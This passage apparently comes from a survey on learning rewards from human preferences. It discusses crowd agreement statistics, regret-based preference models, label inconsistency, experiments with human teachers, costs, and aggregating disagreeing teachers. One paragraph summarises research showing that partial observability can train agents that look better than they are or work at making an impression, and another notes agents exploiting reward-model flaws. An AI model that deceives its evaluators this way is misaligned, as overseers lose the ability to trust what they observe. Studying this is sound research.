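| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
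| 190,000 to 500,000 | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Most of the shortfall is on standing, the easiest task.

### Why more agreement did not lead to better agents

People agreed with each other more as training went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured this with *Fleiss' kappa*, a statistic from 1971 that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here P̄ is the average chance that two people who judged the same pair gave the same answer. P̄ₑ is the chance that their answers would match if each person picked at random according to the overall frequency of each answer. Kappa is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than by chance. If 40% of all answers favour the first clip, 40% favour the second, 15% are ties and 5% are "cannot tell", two random answers match 34.5% of the time. In that case, a kappa of 0.1 means that two people agree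 about 41% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means about 64%.

Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues say that choosing between the two clips probably became easier, because one was more often clearly better. They also say that people became less able to guide the agent as its behaviour approached the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion.

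Both could be true if people increasingly made the same mistakes, because majority voting reduces independent errors but reinforces shared ones. Suppose 60% of people judge a pair correctly. A majority vote among 50 people is then right about 92% of the time, if a coin settles ties. If 60% instead misread the pair in the same way, the vote is wrong about 92% of the time.

The standing task fits this explanation. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most standing pairs, more than they did for the other tasks. Yet over all of training, their labels matched the program's least often on this task, and their agent fell furthest behind. With 50 votes per pair, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. Either most people missed the same thing, or their idea of good standing differed from the one in the task reward.

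The long training after the last answers could also have widened the gap. An agent with 310,000 steps to practise can find and exploit small flaws in its reward model, and by then nobody was correcting it. The program's agents had the same schedule, so the schedule alone cannot explain the difference, but the gap might have been much smaller if people had kept answering until the end.

The scoring is also a problem, because Metcalf and colleagues judged the final agents only by the task reward. The people giving feedback read a description of the task but never saw that reward, and they might have preferred the agents trained on their feedback.

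Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help either. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first round, again with 100 pairs per reward model:

| Pairs used | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pairs with high agreement are probably the obvious ones, so training a reward model only on them gives it few examples of ties or fine distinctions. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the groups with the highest and lowest agreement shared 27 pairs. The test also does not show whether the filter would work in later rounds, when people agreed more.

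Most projects cannot collect 50 answers per pair. If two people agree on an early pair only about 41% of the time, one person's answer is a much noisier label than the crowd's majority. The early results therefore probably overstate the quality of human feedback in an ordinary project.

### Clips that look alike, and details that people cannot see

People have trouble comparing clips that differ only slightly. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare pairs of clips whose returns differed by varying amounts. In one task, for example, people picked the Cheetah that ran faster. The smaller the difference in return, the less often their answers matched the task reward.

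The usual ways of choosing questions make this worse. Mu and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, the disagreement rule favours pairs with similar returns. Suppose several reward models estimate the gap between two segments with random errors of standard deviation 1. Their predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.21 if the true gap is 0, but only about 0.01 if it is 5, because all the models are then confident. The rule therefore tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest. This may be one reason Zhou and Biyik found that chosen questions never beat random ones with crowd workers.

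When Hejna and Sadigh (2022) replaced their simulated teacher with people in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, the pairs chosen for comparison often looked identical, differing only slightly in the positions of a robot's joints. They let people skip such pairs and drew more of the questions at random. Mu and colleagues instead have the agent learn a range of distinct behaviours before the first question, then favour pairs that are both uncertain and likely to differ in quality. Their agents did well with a simulated teacher that guesses on close pairs.

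It also matters who answers. For *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers compared the clips themselves, and they probably made fewer mistakes than people new to the task would. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed methods had been tested with people other than their inventors.

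Other mistakes come from details that a clip does not show. Metcalf and colleagues found that the agent the crowd had taught to walk was running, since both of its feet left the ground. They could not tell from the video whether the agent that was supposed to run ever had both feet off the ground, so the crowd probably could not judge this either.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. If people see only part of what happens but the program is designed as if they see everything, training can favour an agent that looks better than it is, or one that wastes effort on making a good impression. Accounting for the missing information helps, but even when the program has an exact model of what people could not see, several rewards may fit their answers equally well. More answers from the same viewpoint would not identify the right reward, though adding a second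 camera might.

### Weak preferences

Most of the crowd's preferences in the first round were weak. Metcalf and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (an even split) to 1 (a unanimous vote), and most pairs scored below 0.4. A score of 0.4 is a split of about 80 to 20 if only the votes for the two clips count.

Majority labels discard information about the strength of a preference. An 80 to 20 split gets the same label, (1, 0), as a unanimous vote. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the split suggests a gap in returns of ln 4, or about 1.4, but training on the label pushes the reward model towards an ever larger gap. Training on the vote shares instead would keep the information about strength, at least when many people judge each pair.

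Some studies discourage or forbid ties. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid them, and a study of robot navigation by de Heuvel and colleagues, described below, required people to pick one of two paths. A person with no preference then has to guess. Random guesses mostly waste questions, but guesses do more harm if people follow a habit such as picking the clip they saw last.

Rating one clip at a time lets people express small differences. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight participants to rate movements of a reaching robot arm, a one-legged hopping robot or both, with 100 ratings per task. Participants chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one trajectory in certain classes. Participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar task returns, which a simulated rater does only when the returns lie on either side of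 a threshold.

Despite this variation, agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The participants also found the work easy, rating their workload at about 2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The evidence is modest because the study had only eight people and two simple robots, but it fits the first-round result from the crowd that people can often contradict the task reward without making the agent perform much worse.

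Ratings also give many comparisons at once, because any two clips in different classes form an ordered pair. Sorting 100 clips into four equal classes gives 3,750 such pairs. As with rankings, one misplaced clip affects its pairs with dozens of others.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People may also judge clips by something other than the sum of rewards. For example, suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, while in another the car swerves and is only scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so a teacher who adds up rewards prefers the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

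The example comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, who propose that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this the segment's *regret*. It resembles the regret in the theorems above, but applies to a single segment instead of a whole training run. If actions have predictable results,

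$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V\*(s) is the highest return an agent can still get from state s. The chance of preferring a segment follows the same logistic curve as before, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in returns.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1. One two-step clip shows the van driving towards the destination and another shows it driving away. Both clips return −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The van is three steps from the destination at the end of the first clip and seven steps away at the end of the second, so their regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance.

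To find out which formula fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who didn't understand the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

Participants knew the rewards, so Knox and colleagues could calculate how well each formula predicted people's choices. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the participant gave. Regret fit better than summed reward, but both formulas left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

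The regret formula also worked better for learning the reward. With about 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward formula did, and with about 180 or more, both always led to it. On this small task, then, using the wrong formula mainly raised the number of answers needed. However, Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward formula, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

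If people do judge by regret, their answers also help narrow down the added constant that comparisons of summed reward leave undetermined, because a constant that changes which behaviour is best also changes the regret. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers of this kind, a program can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true reward.

The proof assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful when the person is a beginner or the task is difficult. Most programs also still assume that people choose between trajectories by their summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when such a program learns from answers based on regret. The program then learns something closer to a measure of how much worse each action is than the best one, but treats it as a reward.

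### Instructions and interfaces

The way researchers put a question also affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test whether they could get people to answer according to a chosen formula. They tried three methods:

- They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
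- They taught people to calculate one of the two and let them practise.
- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one about immediate outcomes (to encourage summed reward) or about better decision-making (to encourage regret).

The table compares each method with a control group. The last column shows whether reward models trained on the answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

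| Method | Formula encouraged | People (method / control) | Answers closer to the formula? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
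| Training on a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The displayed numbers clearly affected people's answers even though nobody had to use them, so the scores that Cao and colleagues showed their volunteers probably influenced the answers too.

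Learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game seems to have tired people, who reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. Untrained people's answers in the second game still fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward, which supports the earlier finding that people tend to judge decisions.

Training people to add up rewards made their answers agree more closely with that formula but made the learned rewards worse, because sums of rewards leave too much undetermined. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to the game, rewording the question had no significant effect in the intended direction. One version, meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, instead moved answers significantly towards regret.

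Rewording the question takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but the evidence for it comes from very small groups. The statistical tests treat each answer as independent, but 50 answers from one person are not, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

The display can matter as well as the wording. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people the same 25 pairs of robot paths three times: in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the viewpoint of a person standing nearby. People felt more confident when using virtual reality than when watching either video. The paper reports that the interface affected how consistent people's preferences were and how the trained robot moved. But nobody judged the same pair twice on the same interface, so some of the differences in answers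 between interfaces may be ordinary inconsistency.

### The same person asked again

People who label data for language models often disagree. In OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, the contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Researchers can't tell from this figure alone how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from real differences in what people want. To separate the two, they have to ask the same person the same question again.

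Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did something similar with two existing data sets in which people scored material for language models from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, people rated a model's replies. The data set had 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 20% of these pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

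Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They sorted these by the most likely reason:

| Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real preference | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| The person formed a preference on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model |
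| The person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

These shares, including the 57% attributed to people having no real preference, cover only the inconsistent answers, and the researchers had to infer the reasons from the content. Scores out of 100 also vary more easily than comparisons, since someone whose scores all drop by 20 points from one day to the next may still rank every pair in the same order. Still, the results show that a person's answers can change a lot when what they see stays the same. No simulated teacher with a fixed noise rate for all questions reproduces this.

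In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of people also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take these results as evidence that the errors are systematic. A simpler explanation may be that some people scored at random. Random scores between 0 and 100 average 50, and this alone would lower the average for clearly harmful requests. Either way, averaging the scores does not cancel out the errors.

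### When a contradiction is an error

So far, "error" has meant an answer that contradicts the task reward. This definition works for a simulated teacher, but with people it covers several different things. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks. The human labels for Adroit contradict the task reward at rates of 60% and 55%, more often than random answers would. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this, so people must have seen or valued something else.

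A contradiction can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | If the same person answers again | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or a lapse of attention | The answer usually changes | Repeated questions |
| No preference | The answer often changes | Repeated questions, or the option of a tie |
| A missed detail | The answer often stays the same | Slower clips or another camera angle |
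| A judgement of decisions instead of outcomes | The answer usually stays the same | A test of which formula predicts the answers better |
| A different goal | The answer stays the same | A comparison of the finished agents |

Slips are errors, and collecting more answers or correcting for random mistakes can deal with them. A missed detail is also an error, since the person would change the answer after seeing it, but collecting more answers about the same clips will not help. Someone who prefers the car that avoids the crash has made no mistake. The program is using the wrong formula to interpret the answer and needs a different one. If the person has a different goal, the task reward is the wrong standard, at least for an agent that is supposed to serve that person.

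Repeating questions is the easiest of these checks, but few studies of robot behaviour do it. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's choices of what a household robot should do, gives everyone the same 20 scenarios to measure how consistent they are. It then gives inconsistent people less weight when it combines answers, which reduces the effect of slips without penalising people merely for unusual tastes. However, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who consistently misunderstands a question would pass this test.

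The most direct check is to have the teachers compare the agent they trained with one trained on the task reward. If the crowd in Metcalf and colleagues' study had preferred its own standing agent, most of its contradictions would have been legitimate preferences. If it had preferred the program's agent, its earlier answers would have misrepresented what the crowd wanted. This check can still fail when the important detail is hard to see, because people who missed it in a short clip may miss it again in the finished behaviour.

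## Agents trained by people: time, cost and results

Most robotics research uses simulated teachers because human answers are expensive (*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026). A few researchers have trained agents on people's answers, and their results give some idea of how good such agents become and how the time is spent.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People answered 700 questions for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, at three to five seconds each, so a run took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

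With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as an error-free program's answers to equally useful, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder. Even when a program gave the answers, agents never matched ordinary training on Space Invaders and Breakout, although they improved a lot. Agents trained on 5,500 human answers often did about as well as those trained on 3,300 from the program.

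On two tasks, agents learned more from people's preferences than from feedback based on the hidden reward. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first and speed second, and the robot learned considerably more from their answers than from the program's. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes any, so it learns almost nothing from the score at first. People tended to prefer clips in which the car was getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the human-trained agent using only the score.

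On Qbert, a game about hopping across a pyramid of blocks, the agent taught by people never got past the first level. An agent taught by a program eventually did almost as well as one trained the ordinary way. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the 1.7-second clips were too confusing for people to judge.

The evidence for these comparisons is limited because each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the results with a program's answers are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run, so luck may explain some of the differences, including the good results on Ant and Enduro. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual schedule.

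The researchers told the contractors judging Hopper to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For Atari, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes before judging. The researchers also removed the penalty for large forces from the robots' task rewards, because people cannot see forces in a video. The experiments therefore mostly show that people can pass on a goal that someone has already put into words.

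Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on goals with no ready-made reward. They taught Hopper to do backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 answers in less than an hour. They used another 800 answers to teach the Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers gave these answers themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

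### Why the teacher has to stay

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, with a program answering the questions. The most important result for human teachers is that asking all the questions before training generally worked badly, as in the endless Pong rallies described earlier. A teacher therefore usually has to keep answering questions while the agent trains.

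Clip length also affected how much human time was needed. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of answers. Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

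In another test, they trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because reward sizes varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

### A drone that learned to loop

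In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops (powerloops). The drone practised in a simulator, and a person compared 1.25-second clips.

Their method, REC, uses five reward models and builds the spread of their outputs into its predictions. If the average predicted returns of two clips are μ₁ and μ₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first is

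$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For a gap of 1, this gives 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5 but only 64% if both are 2. An extra term in the loss stops the five models from becoming identical, which would make every prediction certain. REC also gives the agent an exploration bonus based on RUNE's, and before each update it restarts the model that predicted the newest answers worst.

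With 1,000 answers from a program, REC reached an average return of 382, compared with 239 for a standard method and 432 for training on the hand-written reward. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations between 81 and 191, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

One person then took over as the teacher and gave usable answers to 1,000 of 1,064 pairs. The whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which version of the policy to keep, and that version flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The policies trained on the program's answers or the hand-written reward did too, so the flights show that the simulator was realistic enough but not that the person was a better teacher. Merk and colleagues also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from human answers alone, with the same settings, and it worked on the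 real drone.

The annotator's choices matched the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding 76 ties. The annotator had designed that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward fails to capture smoothness, timing and visual impression. They also note that a person watching a video cannot see how much energy the drone uses and may judge differently from another angle.

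If the disagreements had been random errors, the 924 answers that weren't ties would have carried only as much information as about 42 correct ones, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreements. Some of them probably do reflect inconsistency, though. The annotator agreed with the reward 66% of the time when it favoured the first clip, but only 55% of the time when it favoured the second. A slight habit of picking the first clip could produce this difference.

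### More labels from the same viewing

Teachers spend much of their time watching clips, so several researchers have tried to get more labels from each viewing. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a tool that arranges clips by similarity around a ring. The user picks two groups of clips and says which is better. The program turns this choice into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, so groups of five and three give five pairs. Using every possible pair, 15 in this example, often left the agent stuck with a mediocre policy.

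Ten people with at least a year of reinforcement learning experience tried both this tool and ordinary pairwise comparison on Hopper, in varying order. They gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool, and the models retrained for about two minutes after each round.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradicted the task reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |
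| Participants whose better agent came from this tool | 3 | 7 |

The group tool also produced 86.7% more labels in the same time. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the better returns are statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time. Participants found the group tool more useful but more demanding.

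The participants' error rates are far below the drone annotator's 39%, probably because the participants had a rule to follow. Their instructions for judging Hopper were almost the same as those from 2017.

It is not clear that grouping helps beyond producing more labels. In simulations with equal numbers of labels, a simulated user who chose the groups deliberately did better than pairwise comparison, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). This user could also see the clips' true returns, which a person cannot. When the program chose the groups, the results were worse than with pairs.

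Kompatscher and colleagues used the tool to teach three new behaviours:

| Behaviour | Labels | Time | Seconds per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah stands up | 601 | 35 minutes | 3.5 |
| Walker does the splits | 616 | 40 minutes | 3.9 |
| Hopper does a double backflip | 1,032 | 34 minutes | 2.0 |

Only the double backflip was clearly faster per label than the single comparisons of 2017.

In an earlier test of group comparison, *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) had people compare a robot's routes through a house to find out how much they cared about things like speed and safety. After 25 comparisons between two groups of two routes, evaluators picked the route meant for a given situation 65.0% of the time, compared with 55.2% after 50 comparisons between two single routes. Group comparison has a similar drawback here, because both methods involve 100 routes, so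 people gave half as many answers but had just as many routes to watch.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people instead named the qualities they cared about, such as speed or carefulness, and said which of two attempts was better on each. For a task in which a real robot arm moves toast to a plate, people gave 1,477 labels for 295 pairs of attempts, about five per pair. Each label took roughly half as long as a single overall judgement, so judging each pair took about two and a half times as long.

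Across four tasks on the real arm, the resulting policies beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 trials per method. Part of the benefit probably comes from asking people clearer questions. If one attempt uses the robot's fingers instead of the spatula and the other drops the toast, people struggle to say which is better overall but can easily say which is more hygienic.

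### Who the teachers were

In several of these studies, the researchers taught the agents themselves. They did so for the 2017 backflips and, because of time constraints, for two of the eight standard robot tasks. They also did so in *CLARIFY*, giving only 20 to 100 answers per run. Researchers make fewer mistakes and may also recognise which small improvements to encourage.

For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs on each of two robot-arm tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human answers with a program's on seven sets of recorded behaviour, with five training runs for each. The average score was 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with the program's. Most of the gap came from two sets of Walker recordings, which scored 91 and 59 with human answers and 108 and 66 with the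 program's. For the four robot-arm sets, four people with no background in robotics gave the human answers, and the scores differed from the program's by less than two points.

This is better evidence than a single run, but the agents learned from fixed recordings, so the teachers didn't have to keep up with an agent whose behaviour was changing. As in the crowd study, the scores came from the task reward, not from the teachers' view of the result.

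### What a run costs

If a teacher gives N answers at s seconds each, and waits w seconds in each of R rounds, the run takes about

$$T = N\,s + R\,w$$

Environment steps enter through w, because the agent practises between rounds.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people took to give feedback and how well the resulting agents drove in a car-racing game. A comparison took 7.1 seconds on average, and 500 of them took 59 minutes. Marking a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.7 seconds, but the best agent trained this way needed 2,205 marks, or 61 minutes. After the first 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons produced clearly better driving than marks did for the same human time. Asking for a safety reason with each comparison raised the average time to 7.9 seconds.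 The car then spent less time on the grass but also covered less of the track.

Waiting was a bigger problem with an older method they tested, which computes each new clip by searching for an informative one. Each clip took over three minutes, so the person waited 242 minutes for 75 clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoided this wait by having the person drive for five minutes in a simulator that a neural network had learned from recordings.

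*LEMUR* (2026) describes runs with two human teachers, who each answered 25 questions in each of eight sessions. The agent practised for 60,000 steps after every session, and training took three to five hours on average. The table compares these runs with the others. Its answering times for the drone and the two teachers assume three to five seconds per answer.

| Run | Answers | Answering | Environment steps | Waiting or computing | Larger part |
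|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | About 5 hours | 50 million | About a day | Computing |
| Drone powerloop | 1,064 | 53–89 minutes | 30 million | 3.2–3.8 hours | Computing |
| Hopper, one session | Varied | 21 minutes | – | 14 minutes | Answering |
| Car racing, comparisons | 500 | 59 minutes | 600,000, recorded beforehand | 5 minutes of driving | Answering |
| Car racing, marks on computed clips | 3,675 | 102 minutes | 600,000, recorded beforehand | 242 minutes | Waiting |
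| Two teachers | 400 | 20–33 minutes | 480,000 | 3–5 hours | Computing |

The car-racing rows do not include the time needed to train the learned simulator. This training took 42 hours on a computing cluster for a harder version of the game, but nobody has to be present while it runs.

Computing takes longest in half of these runs, and still would for the drone and the two teachers if each answer took seven seconds. Asking more efficient questions would therefore save less time than the number of answers suggests. The opposite is true of the crowd study in the previous section, where roughly 280,000 answers would take 230 to 390 hours at three to five seconds each.

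Human feedback makes up a larger share of a run's cost than of its time, because an hour of a person's time usually costs more than an hour of a computer's. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would soon bring little benefit. At 7.1 seconds per answer, the same run would need almost 11 hours of labour, costing $79 at the same wage, and a specialist's time would cost far more.

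The drone's annotator answered about ten questions after every 400,000 steps, which meant working for less than a minute every three or four minutes for almost five hours. Fewer, larger rounds would give the annotator longer breaks, but some questions would still need to come late in training.

On a physical robot, practice would take most of the time. The real drone receives 50 commands per second, so 30 million steps would take about 167 hours of flight. Merk and colleagues avoided this by training in simulation. Torne and colleagues, who worked with a real arm, trained their policies on stored attempts because the usual trial-and-error algorithms need too much practice.

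## Experiments with several teachers who disagree

Many projects divide the questions among several teachers, and most programs treat the answers as if one person had given them. But teachers can disagree for different reasons. Some are less careful, so their answers deserve less weight. Some answer backwards, perhaps because they mixed up the two keys, and a program can use their answers by reversing them. Others disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they want the agent to do something different.

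### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose three teachers rank three clips, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle although each teacher is consistent. Every clip wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is the same for all three. It predicts that either clip in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, although one of them actually wins two-thirds of the time. Three teachers who answered at random would produce the same flat reward.

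Pooling also hides a split between two groups with firm, opposite preferences, as in the earlier example of 73 answers against 27. If 60% of teachers always pick the first clip and 40% always pick the second, the pooled answers look the same as those of one teacher with a weak preference who picks the first clip 60% of the time. Asking everyone the same question twice would distinguish the two cases, because teachers with firm preferences always repeat their answer, while the teacher with a weak preference does so only 52% of the time. But this requires a record of who gave each answer, and *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) notes that public data sets of varied human preferences typically leave this out.

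Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled answers ranks clips by their average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes that the answers are unlimited and that the program draws the pairs uniformly at random. The *Borda count*, a voting rule, would give the same ranking.

The Borda count can override a majority. Suppose three teachers like speed and rank sprinting first, jogging second and walking third, while two others worry about falls and rank jogging first, walking second and sprinting third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, jogging beats sprinting by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five teachers prefer sprinting.

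| Clip | Wins against sprint | Wins against jog | Wins against walk | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Jog | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Walk | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A majority prefers sprinting to either alternative, but jogging gets the highest reward. This may be a sensible compromise, since jogging is everyone's first or second choice. However, the result depends on which clips the program happens to show, and sprinting would get the highest reward without the walking clips.

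It also rewards dishonesty. If the three speed lovers claimed to prefer walking to jogging, jogging's average would fall to 40% and sprinting would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count creates this incentive.

Pooled comparisons also don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications and can mention a grant for people on low incomes. Suppose this slightly annoys 80% of students, who lose 1 each, and helps the other 20%, who gain 10 each. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. If the disagreement is only random noise that affects every option equally,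 the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. One version uses the same formula as the drone experiment, but the spread represents hidden differences between judgements instead of disagreement among reward models. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The share of variation in the model's scores explained by the answers themselves was 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate halves but 0.53 for the combined data. A designer can therefore treat a low share as a sign that the data mix different criteria, though it does not show who used which.

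### A trust value for each teacher

If the program knows who gave each answer, it can learn whom to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit one reward for everybody and give each teacher k a trust value αₖ:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the earlier formula with the steadiness parameter β, except that the program learns β and allows it to be negative. The method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds this formula to PEBBLE.

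After each answer, the program changes the teacher's trust in proportion to

$$(y-P_k)(R_1-R_2)$$

where y is 1 if the teacher chose the first segment and 0 otherwise. Suppose a teacher's trust is 0.5 and the gap in returns is 2, so the predicted chance of choosing the first segment is 73%. Choosing it pushes trust up with a force of 0.54, and choosing the other pushes it down with a force of 1.46. A teacher who nearly always agrees with the reward therefore gains trust. For one who answers at random, the average push is 0.46 downwards, and it fades to nothing as trust approaches zero. A backwards teacher keeps pushing trust down until it is negative, and from then on the program reads each of that teacher's answers in reverse.

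These updates only make sense if the reward already has the right sign, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, the data might suggest that three teachers are reliable and one answers backwards. They would fit exactly as well if the goal were the opposite, one teacher were reliable and three answered backwards, and collecting more answers cannot show which explanation is true.

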